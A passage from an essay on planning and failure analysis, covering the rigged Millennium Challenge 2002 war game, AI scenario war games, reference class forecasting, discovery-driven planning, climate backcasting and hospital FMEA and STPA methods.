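Kernan had a good reason to restore the fleet. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a landing, and he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that killing a force on the first day would waste the next 13 days, according to a blogger's review of the official explanations, *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). According to Naval Gazing, an early red victory followed by a reset is common in exercises.

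But the controllers also changed the score, ruling that red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. Van Riper says they chose that number by working out how many ships blue needed to continue. They could have given blue a new fleet so that the troops could train, and still recorded the loss of the old one. Changing the result made it harder for anyone who wasn't there to learn from the game.

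The restrictions that followed did more damage. By 29 July the night rules allowed blue, but not red, to start a fight. That day the exercise director began sending orders directly to red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The controllers told red to leave its air defences where blue could destroy them and not to fire on the troop transports. They twice refused to let red use chemical weapons. When blue could not assemble enough troops to take four islands, the controllers had red surrender two of them. Blue failed to find the red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

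Some of these decisions had practical reasons. Kernan explained that a real commander whose landing site was contaminated would wait or land somewhere else, but the live troops had no other site and no time to wait. Together, though, the decisions removed the opponent from the game. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had "built backward" most of the later encounters from the result they wanted.

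Blue also had equipment that it could not have had in 2007. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He advised against drawing any conclusion from blue's success in missile defence. Otherwise, someone using the game to choose weapons might have concluded that the defence worked, when the controllers had assumed that the navy would have the missiles.

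### What the military did with the result

Senior officers publicly denied that anyone had rigged the exercise. The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise "a major milestone". But deeper in the report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured that the blue team would win. The public could not read this passage until about ten years later.

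The game had some effect on decisions. Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. One of the two he held back was effects-based operations, which combines military force with diplomatic and other pressure. He gave practical reasons, such as missing tools, and didn't mention the lost fleet. Bell became an advocate of red teams and estimates that he set up at least 20 in later commands.

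The effect of Millennium Challenge on the Iraq war is harder to find. Jones reports that Rumsfeld asked Kernan what the exercise had taught that "we ought to apply to Iraq". Zenko concludes that Rumsfeld and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news. Even a better game would not have fixed the gap in the Iraq plan, because Millennium Challenge was about the fighting, while Desert Crossing had dealt with the aftermath.

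Zenko puts only part of the blame on the controllers. Congress had asked for one event to be both a live exercise and a test of new ideas, and a red commander who is free to win can wreck a live exercise on its first day. Van Riper was also a known critic of the concepts and wanted to expose their weaknesses. That made him more like the sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments than like a devil's advocate, and probably a better opponent. It also gave his superiors an easy reason to discount his complaints.

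Kernan would have preferred to test such concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and play again. An organisation could then let the red team win several times and revise its plan before any troops leave their bases.

### The Japanese game before Midway

The usual example of planners overruling a war game is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japanese officers played through their plan and lost several aircraft carriers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the battle. American planes then sank four Japanese carriers in the actual battle. The story comes mainly from a memoir by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and historians have found serious errors in Fuchida's account of the battle. Reducing the number of hits may also have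 been realistic. In the memoir, land-based bombers hit the carriers in the game, but in the battle such bombers hit none of them, and planes from American carriers did the damage. But the game had also raised the question of what the fleet would do if it was attacked while its own planes were away bombing Midway, and cancelling the losses made that question easier to drop.

### War games about advanced AI

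AI researchers took up these methods recently. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) noted that nobody had yet used role-play to study the future of AI, although armies had used war games since the late eighteenth century. Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of this work, now has one of the longest records. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

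In the basic version, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows what has to be invented first. It also chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, so a government that uses both on a treaty has none left that turn for a cyberattack. The teams commit to their moves without seeing one another's, so a company that wants to slow down for safety has to decide before it knows whether its rival will do the same. A facilitator then works out the results.

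Several patterns recurred across the games. Races between the teams made the situation less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Companies' interests diverged from those of their governments, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. A planner whose theory of victory ends with a signed treaty could learn from this that the plan can still fail after the treaty is signed.

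Gruetzemacher and colleagues are clear about the limits of their evidence. It comes from a structured interview in which three senior facilitators described what they took from the games. The game is primarily for teaching, and is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI as well as to explore the future. Players may therefore see danger in racing because they have just learned that it is dangerous. The researchers didn't measure whether players changed any plan afterwards, and they leave the game's effect on participants to separate work.

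The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop war games to help it write "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. In one ending the race continues, and in the other the leading company slows down. After publication, a reader objected that the scenario ignored strategies available to the parties. A member of the team agreed that the strategies were plausible but said that none had come up in the war games, and acknowledged that the players might have lacked imagination.

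The group has since varied its starting assumptions. In one version, the American administration is more alarmed about AI and more competent than the designers expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In another, China's leaders have these qualities. After one of the games, a player thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal earlier, and wanted to try again. Replaying a game with different assumptions takes little effort and helps show which parts of a plan depend on who is in charge. A single game could easily mislead, since its outcome may have depended on how cautious one team was that afternoon.

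RAND has run the most exercises. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of them, with players from government, industry, universities and other countries. Each one presents an acute crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). Someone acting as the president's national security adviser leads the players' discussion. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, in *Infinite Potential*) ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times. In it, the players form a committee of the National Security Council and recommend a response.

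*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published set of games, ten runs of a scenario called Viral Uplift with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice depended on how they answered a few questions, such as whether AI only helps people who could already make such weapons or enables others to make them too, and whether governments should restrict the AI models or pursue particular groups. Planners can use these results to see which disputed assumptions change what experienced people would do.

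The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They had just played through a simulated pandemic, so their choice is weak evidence that surveillance matters more than, say, protecting AI models from theft. A scenario that began with a stolen model might have produced the opposite ranking.

These exercises also have no opponent like Van Riper, who was useful because he was trying to beat the other side. Everyone in the room advises the same government, and the organisers write the crisis. The players can discover that they disagree or that nobody has the authority to act. Intelligence Rising has rival teams, so it is better suited to finding out how others might react to a plan.

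Governments have begun to hold their own scenario exercises. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, spent a full day on AI scenarios. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging scenarios, and describes its findings as preliminary.

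So far these games have produced lessons, scenarios and recommendations, but it is hard to name a law or company policy that changed because of one. RAND is still working towards practical use. Girven, one of its researchers, wrote that the team would eventually combine the results of different scenarios into recommendations for decision-makers. Some effects may be invisible, since an official may use a lesson from a game years later without saying where it came from. But Bell could say what he did after Millennium Challenge, and the organisers of AI games could ask their players a year later what they did after playing.

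### Possible reactions and likely ones

A war game can show that a reaction is possible and that someone in the opponent's position might choose it, but not how likely the reaction is. Van Riper struck first, but nobody knows how many of ten other generals would have done so, or whether any real Gulf commander would.

Repeating a war game a few times provides only weak evidence that a reaction is rare. If a particular reaction, such as a rival stealing the leading AI model, never comes up in four runs, it could still occur in as many as 53% of such games, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to 26% after ten runs and about 7% after 43. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they aren't if the same people design and referee them all. They also apply only to games with the same rules and similar players. Real leaders could behave quite differently, however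 many games are run, if they have more to lose than the players or better information.

The dispute over Van Riper's conduct was partly about this distinction. When he complained to Kernan, he was told that he was playing out of character and that a real enemy would never have done what he did. The exercise director used the same argument to forbid chemical weapons. Van Riper answered that the character he had been given clearly would use them if American troops invaded. The controllers were excluding a possible move because they judged it unlikely. They could have let him make it, seen whether blue had an answer, and argued about the odds afterward.

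They made a related mistake when blue bombed red's communications. They assumed that red would switch to mobile phones and satellite links, which blue could intercept, because that is what they would have done. It took detailed briefings to persuade them that red was relying on couriers. An AI company that plays its own rivals, or an American team that plays China, can easily make the same mistake. People who have worked for the other side, or at least studied it closely, should make better opponents.

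The referee affects the outcome of a war game as much as the players do. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* quotes a participant who had also played the AI Futures Project's game. The participant wished for a simulation that could respond accurately to creative strategies, because the results seemed limited by the quick decisions the game master had time to make. In an AI game, these decisions include how hard alignment is and whether a safeguard holds. A referee who thinks alignment is easy will run games in which careful companies win. The ending mostly reflects what the referee already believed, though the players' choices may still be informative.

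Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Bartels that helps match a game to its purpose. A game can be used to draw out how experts think a problem works, or to compare results after changing one condition, as the AI Futures Project did by making different governments competent. It can also be used to find new options or to judge what players do against a standard. Joint Forces Command wanted to judge its concepts, but after 29 July it was running a training exercise. Training was a reasonable use of the troops' time, but the results could no longer count as a test of the concepts.

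Some AI plans already contain rules that a rival team could attack. Players told to keep their company ahead under Amodei's proposed waiting period might argue over what counts as a new model, or move the work to a country without the rule. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI about limits based on loss was a public test of this kind, and unlike most war game players, he had a real stake in the outcome.

Before such a game, the planners could write down which results would make them change the rule, and have someone outside the team check whether they follow through. They could also agree that the referee may restart the game after a loss but must keep the loss on the record. For example, if a rival team defeats the waiting period on the first morning, the players can reset and continue in the afternoon.

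## Records from business, public works and climate policy

Records of finished projects can show how often plans fail, which a war game can't. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, has built the best-known collection. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report on more than 16,000 large projects, such as railways, dams and computer systems. About 48% stayed within budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

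Flyvbjerg's older figures for transport are worse on cost. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 258 projects in 20 countries and reports that nine out of ten projects went over budget. *From Nobel Prize to project management* puts the average overrun at about 20% on roads, 34% on bridges and tunnels and 45% on railways, and finds that estimates had not improved in 70 years.

Shortfalls in benefits are a closer parallel to a safety plan that people carry out in full but that makes no one safer. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives both costs and benefits for 12 urban rail projects. On average, they cost 40.3% more and carried 47.8% less traffic than planned. These averages imply that each passenger cost about 2.7 times as much as planned, and the shortfall in passengers accounts for more of that increase than the overspending.

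Chapman found much better results in Sweden, where road and rail projects had a typical cost overrun of 2.7% and 93% of the road projects achieved their intended benefits. He argues that these results count against the idea that planners everywhere are too optimistic or misleading. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of statistic, because a few very large overruns can greatly raise the average even when the typical project stays close to its budget.

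Flyvbjerg blames overruns on planners' sincere over-optimism and on promoters who understate costs to win approval. Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel tunnel, told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80% over budget. An AI company that publishes a safety plan may also be tempted to understate what the plan requires, because a plan that looks cheap and quick is easier to defend to investors and governments.

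The records give a planner a rough idea of how often confident plans disappoint, though they rarely say whether anyone planned backward.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is *reference class forecasting*, which grew out of the work by Kahneman and Tversky that also produced the planning fallacy. It has three steps:

1. Find finished projects similar to the new one. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends at least 20 to 30.
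2. Work out how far each one went over its estimate, and arrange the results from smallest to largest.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate by the corresponding amount.

*Survival of the Unfittest* gives the example of a railway estimated to cost £4 billion. Half of comparable railways exceeded their estimates by more than about 40%, so a government that accepts a 50% risk of an overrun should add £1.6 billion to the estimate. About one in ten exceeded their estimates by more than 68%, so a government that accepts only a 10% risk should add £2.7 billion.

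The planner doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, because the record already covers strikes, bad soil and political delays, including ones she would never have thought of. A pre-mortem, by contrast, helps her identify reasons for failure but not estimate how likely failure is.

After-the-fact tests of the method need careful reading. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) tested it on 18 road projects. The analysts set aside one project at a time and used the other 17 to calculate a budget increase, or uplift. The uplift meant to give a 50% chance of staying within budget would have been enough for 9 of the 18 projects, and the one meant to give an 80% chance would have been enough for 14.

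That result looks almost perfect because the arithmetic guarantees it. The middle value of the other 17 projects is above any project removed from the lower half of the ranking and below any removed from the upper half. The answer is therefore 9 for almost any 18 numbers, and similar reasoning gives about 14 for the higher uplift. The test provides no evidence about whether past overruns predict future ones.

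In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) used real forecasts instead. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. An earlier government review of 50 large public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Park found an average of 5% among 39 transport projects that the government approved after the change.

She also compared them with 68 American projects planned without the method. British budgets were supposed to give a 50% chance of avoiding an overrun, and 62% of the projects avoided one. American budgets were supposed to give a 70% chance, but only 53% of the projects avoided one. This is decent evidence that the British estimates were less prone to understating the risk of an overrun.

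It is weaker evidence that the method caused the fall from 38% to 5%. The earlier review covered more than transport, and the American projects, which did not use the method, went over budget by only 7.7% on average. Park also left out cancelled projects and cost increases that came before approval. The method also did little to narrow the range of results. The median British project cost about 5% less than its budget, but the worst cost 176% more.

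Park also describes a disagreement about politics. Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little where promoters deliberately understate costs. Kahneman thought it could still help if an independent agency made the check, because the agency would start from past results rather than the promoter's story. Bigger budgets also have a drawback, since managers with spare money are more likely to spend it.

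The method fails when there are no comparable past projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that it does not apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. A plan for superintelligent AI has the same problem more severely, but some parts of it have precedents. A planner could look up how long governments took to agree on past arms treaties and start inspections, how often companies kept voluntary promises, or how late large security upgrades were. If those records suggest that an inspection system takes eight years and the plan allows three, the planner can see the problem without forecasting AI.

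### Discovery-driven planning

Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan wrote *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995) for companies that are starting an unfamiliar business and have few past cases to consult. McGrath's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) restates its first principle as starting with the future and working back. Unlike most backcasts, the method also requires the planner to write down every assumption and arrange to test it.

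McGrath gives the example of a writer who wants to live on a paid newsletter and sets a goal of earning $100,000 a year. The platform and the payment company take about 16% of each $10 monthly subscription, so readers have to pay about $119,000 a year in total, which requires 992 subscribers paying every month. If one visitor in five subscribes, the writer needs nearly 5,000 visitors.

The assumption that one in five readers will pay is only a guess, and McGrath calls the rate "really high", so the writer tests it at a checkpoint. She offers the newsletter free for three months, then asks readers to pay. If only 2% agree, she learns before giving up her job that she needs nearly 50,000 readers. McGrath wants planners to write assumptions down because people soon forget them or begin to treat them as facts.

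She and MacMillan used Euro Disney, which opened near Paris in April 1992, as their example of what happens without such checks. According to Carlyle (2021), in *Euro Disneyland Opens*, Disney expected 11 million visitors in the first year, each spending an average of $33 on goods as well as paying for admission and accommodation. It built six hotels with 5,200 rooms. Louie (2008), in *Disneyland Paris*, describes several assumptions that failed:

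| What Disney assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Families would stay about four days, as in the American parks | They stayed two |
| Visitors would eat at different times, many while walking | Most wanted to sit down for lunch between 12:00 and 1:30 |
| Visitors would spend freely on souvenirs | They bought much less |

Length of stay mattered most for the hotels. Filling a room for a year takes about 91 bookings if guests stay four nights and about 182 if they stay two. In October 1992 Disney closed the largest hotel, which had 1,100 rooms, until spring.

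Accounts of the failure differ. Carlyle says that attendance fell short of 11 million. A Simple Model's *Models, Assumptions and Disney's Disaster in Paris*, which summarises a book by the management scholar Clayton Christensen, says that 11 million people came but stayed one day instead of three, because the park had 15 rides and Disney's other parks had 45. Louie and A Simple Model give different figures for the length of stay, but both say visitors left much sooner than Disney expected, so the expected length of stay was a load-bearing assumption. Disney could have tested it by opening one or two hotels and waiting a season before building the rest.

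Disney's planners had also used past cases, expecting cold winters to cause no trouble because Tokyo's park did well in similar weather. But Disney had only three earlier parks, all successes, so the planners could learn little from them about how a park fails.

There is little evidence that discovery-driven planning (DDP) improves results. Clay Christensen wrote in 2008 that it could greatly raise the success rate of new ventures, but that is an expert's opinion (reprinted in Rita McGrath's *Professor Clay Christensen endorses DDP in January 2008 HBR, "Innovation Killers"*, 2008). McGrath, who sells a tool for DDP, says that it works well under high uncertainty.

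The closest experiment covered only the second half of the method, testing assumptions. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues trained 116 Italian start-ups and taught a random half of them to state their assumptions as hypotheses and test them. Those companies performed better than the rest and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Neither group had to work back from a required profit, so the benefit came from testing assumptions and did not depend on planning backward.

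### Scenario planning at Shell and in experiments

Checkpoints help with assumptions that a planner can test easily. Companies can't run a trial of a war or an oil embargo, so some prepare for several possible futures instead. Royal Dutch Shell made this practice, called *scenario planning*, famous in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985).

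Most oil executives then expected supply to keep growing at low prices. Wack's team asked what the oil-producing countries would want, and noticed that some, such as Saudi Arabia, already earned more than they could easily spend and so had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team then worked out that the future the executives expected would require three miracles at once. Companies would have to find and develop enormous new fields, producing countries would have to sell as much as consumers wanted, and nothing could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity to make up for a war or an accident.

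Wack's three-miracle scenario used backward planning to expose missing conditions. His team at Shell took the success managers were counting on and asked who would have to do what to bring it about. When oil prices jumped in 1973, Shell was better prepared than many of its competitors. But this is one company in one crisis, as told by Wack, who ran the exercise. He also admitted that his earlier scenarios had laid out the uncertainties without changing what managers did.

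Experiments have had mixed results on how scenarios affect people's judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviews two earlier ones. Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, so they were less confident than before. Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in forecasts of matters such as world population. Only Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment had a control group.

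Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely, and this helps them take seriously a future they would otherwise ignore. The same bias could lead a planner who writes a vivid account of success to think that success is more likely than it is.

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on transport planners, company managers and other experts who were advising American agencies on real investments over 30 years. Each expert judged a list of projects, spent several hours working within one scenario, and then compared results with people who had used the other scenarios. The experts' average confidence hardly changed, and in the second study it was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% after.

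Working within a single scenario changed which projects the experts favoured. Of all the judgements they changed, 47% became more favourable, but the figure was 63% for projects that their group had found useful in its scenario. Experts who had been certain beforehand were much less likely to change their judgements. Planning backward from one future carries a similar risk, because spending time in that future may make the steps that suit it look better than they are.

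People became somewhat more flexible after comparing several scenarios. In the third study, the share who recommended committing to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options nearly doubled to 23%. These studies had no control group either, so some of the change may have come from a day of discussion with other experts.

The wording of the task also matters. Facilitators usually ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people for high and low values of British house prices and deaths from COVID-19 a few months to a year ahead. Some people gave probable values, some plausible ones and some surprising ones. For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £193,000 for surprising values, £91,000 for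 plausible ones and £76,000 for probable ones.

So a team that asks for plausible futures may get little beyond what it already expects. But wider ranges aren't necessarily more accurate, and the participants were not experts. An AI company could ask its planners for a surprising way a rival might respond to a pause, then judge separately whether to prepare for it.

### Climate targets and carbon removal

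Climate researchers have used backcasting on the largest scale. Governments set a limit on warming, such as 2°C, and researchers work back to the changes in energy, farming and industry that would keep warming within it. They use *integrated assessment models*, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and climate. Typically they fix the limit and have the model search for the cheapest path that meets it.

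Suppose, as an invented example, that the world can emit another 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still meet its climate target, and that it now emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they have to reach zero in 40 years. If governments wait ten years, they use up 400 billion tonnes, and emissions must then reach zero in 20 years. If researchers think that is too fast and keep the 40-year decline in their plan, the world emits 400 billion tonnes too much. Their plan can still meet the target if they assume that somebody will later take 10 billion tonnes a year out of the air for 40 years.

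The usual candidate was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and power stations burn them, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. Kevin Anderson, a British climate scientist, pointed out in *Duality in Climate Science* (2015) that the scenario database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) contained 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, and that modellers had assumed large-scale carbon removal in 344 of them. In the other 56, emissions peaked around 2010, which had not happened.

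Late removal looked attractive because modellers usually discount future spending, often by about 5% a year, on the reasoning that people will be richer later and that money invested now will grow. At that rate, removing a tonne for $100 in 60 years counts as little more than $5 today. A model that minimises cost will therefore postpone much of the work if its users allow it.

Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) that relying on future carbon removal was a high-stakes gamble. If governments cut emissions more slowly because they expect removal, and removal then fails, the world will be locked into more warming. They estimated that the crops needed for removal would typically cover one to two times the area of India. They supported research into carbon removal but wanted governments to plan as though it would not work at scale.

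Modellers had partly disclosed the problem themselves. For its 2014 assessment, the IPCC compared runs in which modellers ruled out or limited particular technologies, a test that clearly shows which assumptions a plan depends on. Giving up nuclear power raised the cost of a 2°C path by about 7%, and limiting wind and solar power raised it by about 6%. Ruling out carbon capture raised it by about 138%, and only four models found a solution without it.

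The 138% probably understates the difficulty, because a model run that finds no solution produces no cost estimate. Tavoni and Tol had warned in *Counting Only the Hits?* (2010) that averaging only the runs that reached the target conditions on success and makes the hardest targets look cheaper than they are.

Detlef van Vuuren and other modellers replied in *Open Discussion of Negative Emissions Is Urgently Needed* (2017). They agreed that the assumption deserved more debate, but pointed out that scenarios explore what a target would require and don't predict what will happen. The alternatives are uncertain too. Van Vuuren and colleagues showed in 2018 that changes in diet, faster electrification and other measures could greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the need for removal in 1.5°C scenarios. The same year, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues published a 1.5°C path without carbon capture and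 storage. It depends instead on difficult changes in the way people live, with the world's energy use falling by about 40% by 2050.

In *A New Scenario Logic for the Paris Agreement Long-Term Temperature Goal* (2019), Joeri Rogelj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the target modellers used. Many had required only that warming be within the limit in 2100, so a path could exceed the limit for decades and then come back down. They proposed limiting peak warming instead and treating any later carbon dioxide removal as a separate decision. This takes away much of the freedom to postpone emissions cuts.

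Actual carbon dioxide removal is far below what many scenarios need. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) estimates that people remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, including bioenergy with carbon capture, account for about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a tenth of one percent of the total. Smith and colleagues found in 2016 that typical 2°C scenarios had bioenergy with carbon capture removing about 12 billion tonnes a year by 2100.

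Most of that removal was due after 2050, so today's low figure doesn't prove the scenarios wrong. To reach even 1 billion tonnes a year by 2050, the newer methods would have to grow about 29% every year from 2024. Solar power has grown that fast for long periods, but customers wanted the electricity. Companies have little reason to pay for carbon removal unless governments require it or pay for it.

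### The least constrained assumption

The climate scenarios show how planning backward from a target can hide how hard the target is to reach. The planners fix the target, and known facts, such as past emissions and how long power stations last, fix much of the rest. Each year of delay makes the target harder to reach, so the planners compensate with a more optimistic assumption where the evidence constrains them least, usually about a technology that nobody has yet used at scale. The plan still reaches its goal on paper, so readers may not notice that it has become less likely to work.

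This can happen without dishonesty. McGrath's newsletter writer needs $100,000 and can look up the platform's fees, but she has no data on how many readers will pay. If she can find only 5,000 visitors, she can still balance the plan by assuming that one in five will subscribe.

In AI safety plans, the equivalent assumption is often how much alignment research AI systems will do. Suppose the research would take people ten years and competition leaves only two. The supporters of the 2024 plan hoped that AI would double or triple researchers' productivity, but even tripling it would fit only six years of work into two. A planner who has fixed both the goal and the date may write down a fivefold increase because the plan needs it. Developers can measure how much AI speeds up research on today's systems, but not on systems that don't exist yet.

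The climate modellers' test would work here too. A planning team could cap the speed-up at what developers have already measured and see whether the plan still reaches its goal. If it doesn't, the team should publish that result with the plan, so readers can see how much it depends on the larger figure. The team could then look for more time, choose a more modest goal, or decide what evidence would justify raising the cap.

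## Failure analysis in hospitals, aviation and AI

One failure-first method, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), spread from the aerospace and car industries to hospitals in the early 1990s. Hospitals keep records of incidents, so researchers can check a team's list of possible failures against what went wrong. In one English study, teams using FMEA listed the kinds of failure behind 13 of 22 reported incidents, but missed the most common kind.

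### Scoring failures one at a time

A hospital team using FMEA goes through five steps:

1. Choose a risky process, such as giving a particular drug.
2. Bring together people from the professions that carry it out.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart and list how each step could fail, with causes and effects.
4. Score each failure.
5. Recommend changes.

The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how much harm it would do, how often it would happen, and how hard it would be to notice in time. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

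Suppose a team is analysing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. It scores two failures (the failures are invented):

| Failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives a dose two hours late | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Doctor prescribes far too much | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

The two failures tie, but if the team decides it underrated both severities by one point, the late dose rises to 256 and the overdose only to 216, so the late dose comes first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) uses the same scores to show why the multiplication is unsound. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the study's probability scale, a 5 meant once every six months, an 8 once a month and a 9 once every three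 or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore multiplied the frequency by six, and going from 8 to 9 multiplied it by eight or nine.

The ranking matters because teams seldom deal with the whole list. *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR‐Linac adapt‐to‐shape workflow* identified 264 possible failures in treatment on a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner, and discussed remedies for the 82 that ranked high. If the scores were misleading, some of the other 182 may have deserved the attention more.

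### The missed doses

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues set up two teams at two large teaching hospitals run by the same English health trust. The teams separately analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. They agreed on the main steps, which also matched what a researcher saw while shadowing pharmacists for two weeks. But anyone on the ward can observe those steps, so agreement on them is little evidence that the teams could foresee failures.

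A senior doctor who hadn't taken part noticed that the teams had left out important failures, including errors in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. The researchers asked 56 people for comments and only three replied, so the others might have found more.

The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for the previous three years and found 22 relevant incidents. The teams had not foreseen nine of them: seven missed doses and two cases in which a doctor prescribed the drug by the wrong route. All nine had happened in the teams' own hospitals before the teams met. The teams could have found the missed doses by reading the database, but they relied on their own experience.

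The gap may exist because people who go through a process step by step tend to ask how each step could go wrong, and a missed dose is a step that never happens. Such an omission is a small example of a missing condition.

The teams' scores didn't match the records well either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also rated the failures as more severe, and Shebl and colleagues suggest that they may have presumed the worst effects. But staff don't report every incident, so the teams' frequency estimates may have been more accurate than the database. Because there were so few incidents, the comparison is better evidence about what the teams overlooked than about how well they judged frequency.

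An organisation can estimate how many failures it has overlooked by having two teams work separately. Suppose each team lists 50 failures and 25 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the failures on the first team's list, so if the teams work independently, it has probably found about half of all failures, which makes the total about 100. The two lists together contain 75 different failures, which leaves about 25 that neither team found. If both teams have the same blind spot, as Shebl's teams did with missed doses, the true number is higher.

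FMEA also takes time that staff may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Seven were not completed because participants had no time, and three because the person responsible thought the analysis unnecessary. The person responsible was always in charge of the unit or the process, so a manager confident her process was safe could decide not to examine it.

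### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a newer method designed to find accidents that can happen even when every part works. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a missile program, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the dangerous situations that could lead to them.
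2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information each controller receives.
3. For each action a controller can take, ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could lead the controller to do that, such as wrong or missing information.

Suppose a nurse has to hold each dose of vancomycin until the laboratory reports the level in the patient's blood. The laboratory has to reject any sample whose form doesn't give the time of the last dose, and it sends rejected forms to the doctor's office. The doctor is on the ward all day and doesn't read them until evening. Everyone has followed the rules and no equipment has failed, but the patient has missed a dose. An FMEA team might think of this, but its flowchart leads it to examine one step at a time.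 In the third step of STPA, the team has to consider what happens if nobody gives the dose, and in the fourth it traces the cause to the form in the doctor's office.

An AI company could draw a similar diagram of its models, automated monitors, safety staff and managers. It might find that the safety staff expect the managers to stop a model when a monitor raises an alarm, while the managers wait for the safety staff to recommend stopping it.

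The result still depends on who and what the analysts include in the diagram. If they include only people and systems inside the company, they leave out a rival whose next launch could lead managers to shorten the tests. The analysts also have to predict how a controller will behave, and they can easily assume that people will do what their job descriptions require.

### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

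A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, both soon after take-off. All 346 people on board the two planes died. Boeing had included the hazard behind both crashes in its safety assessment but underestimated it, because Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

Aircraft makers use FMEA alongside other methods. In a fault tree, engineers start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it, which is backward planning with a failure as the end point. In a functional hazard assessment, they rate how serious each kind of malfunction would be, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs.

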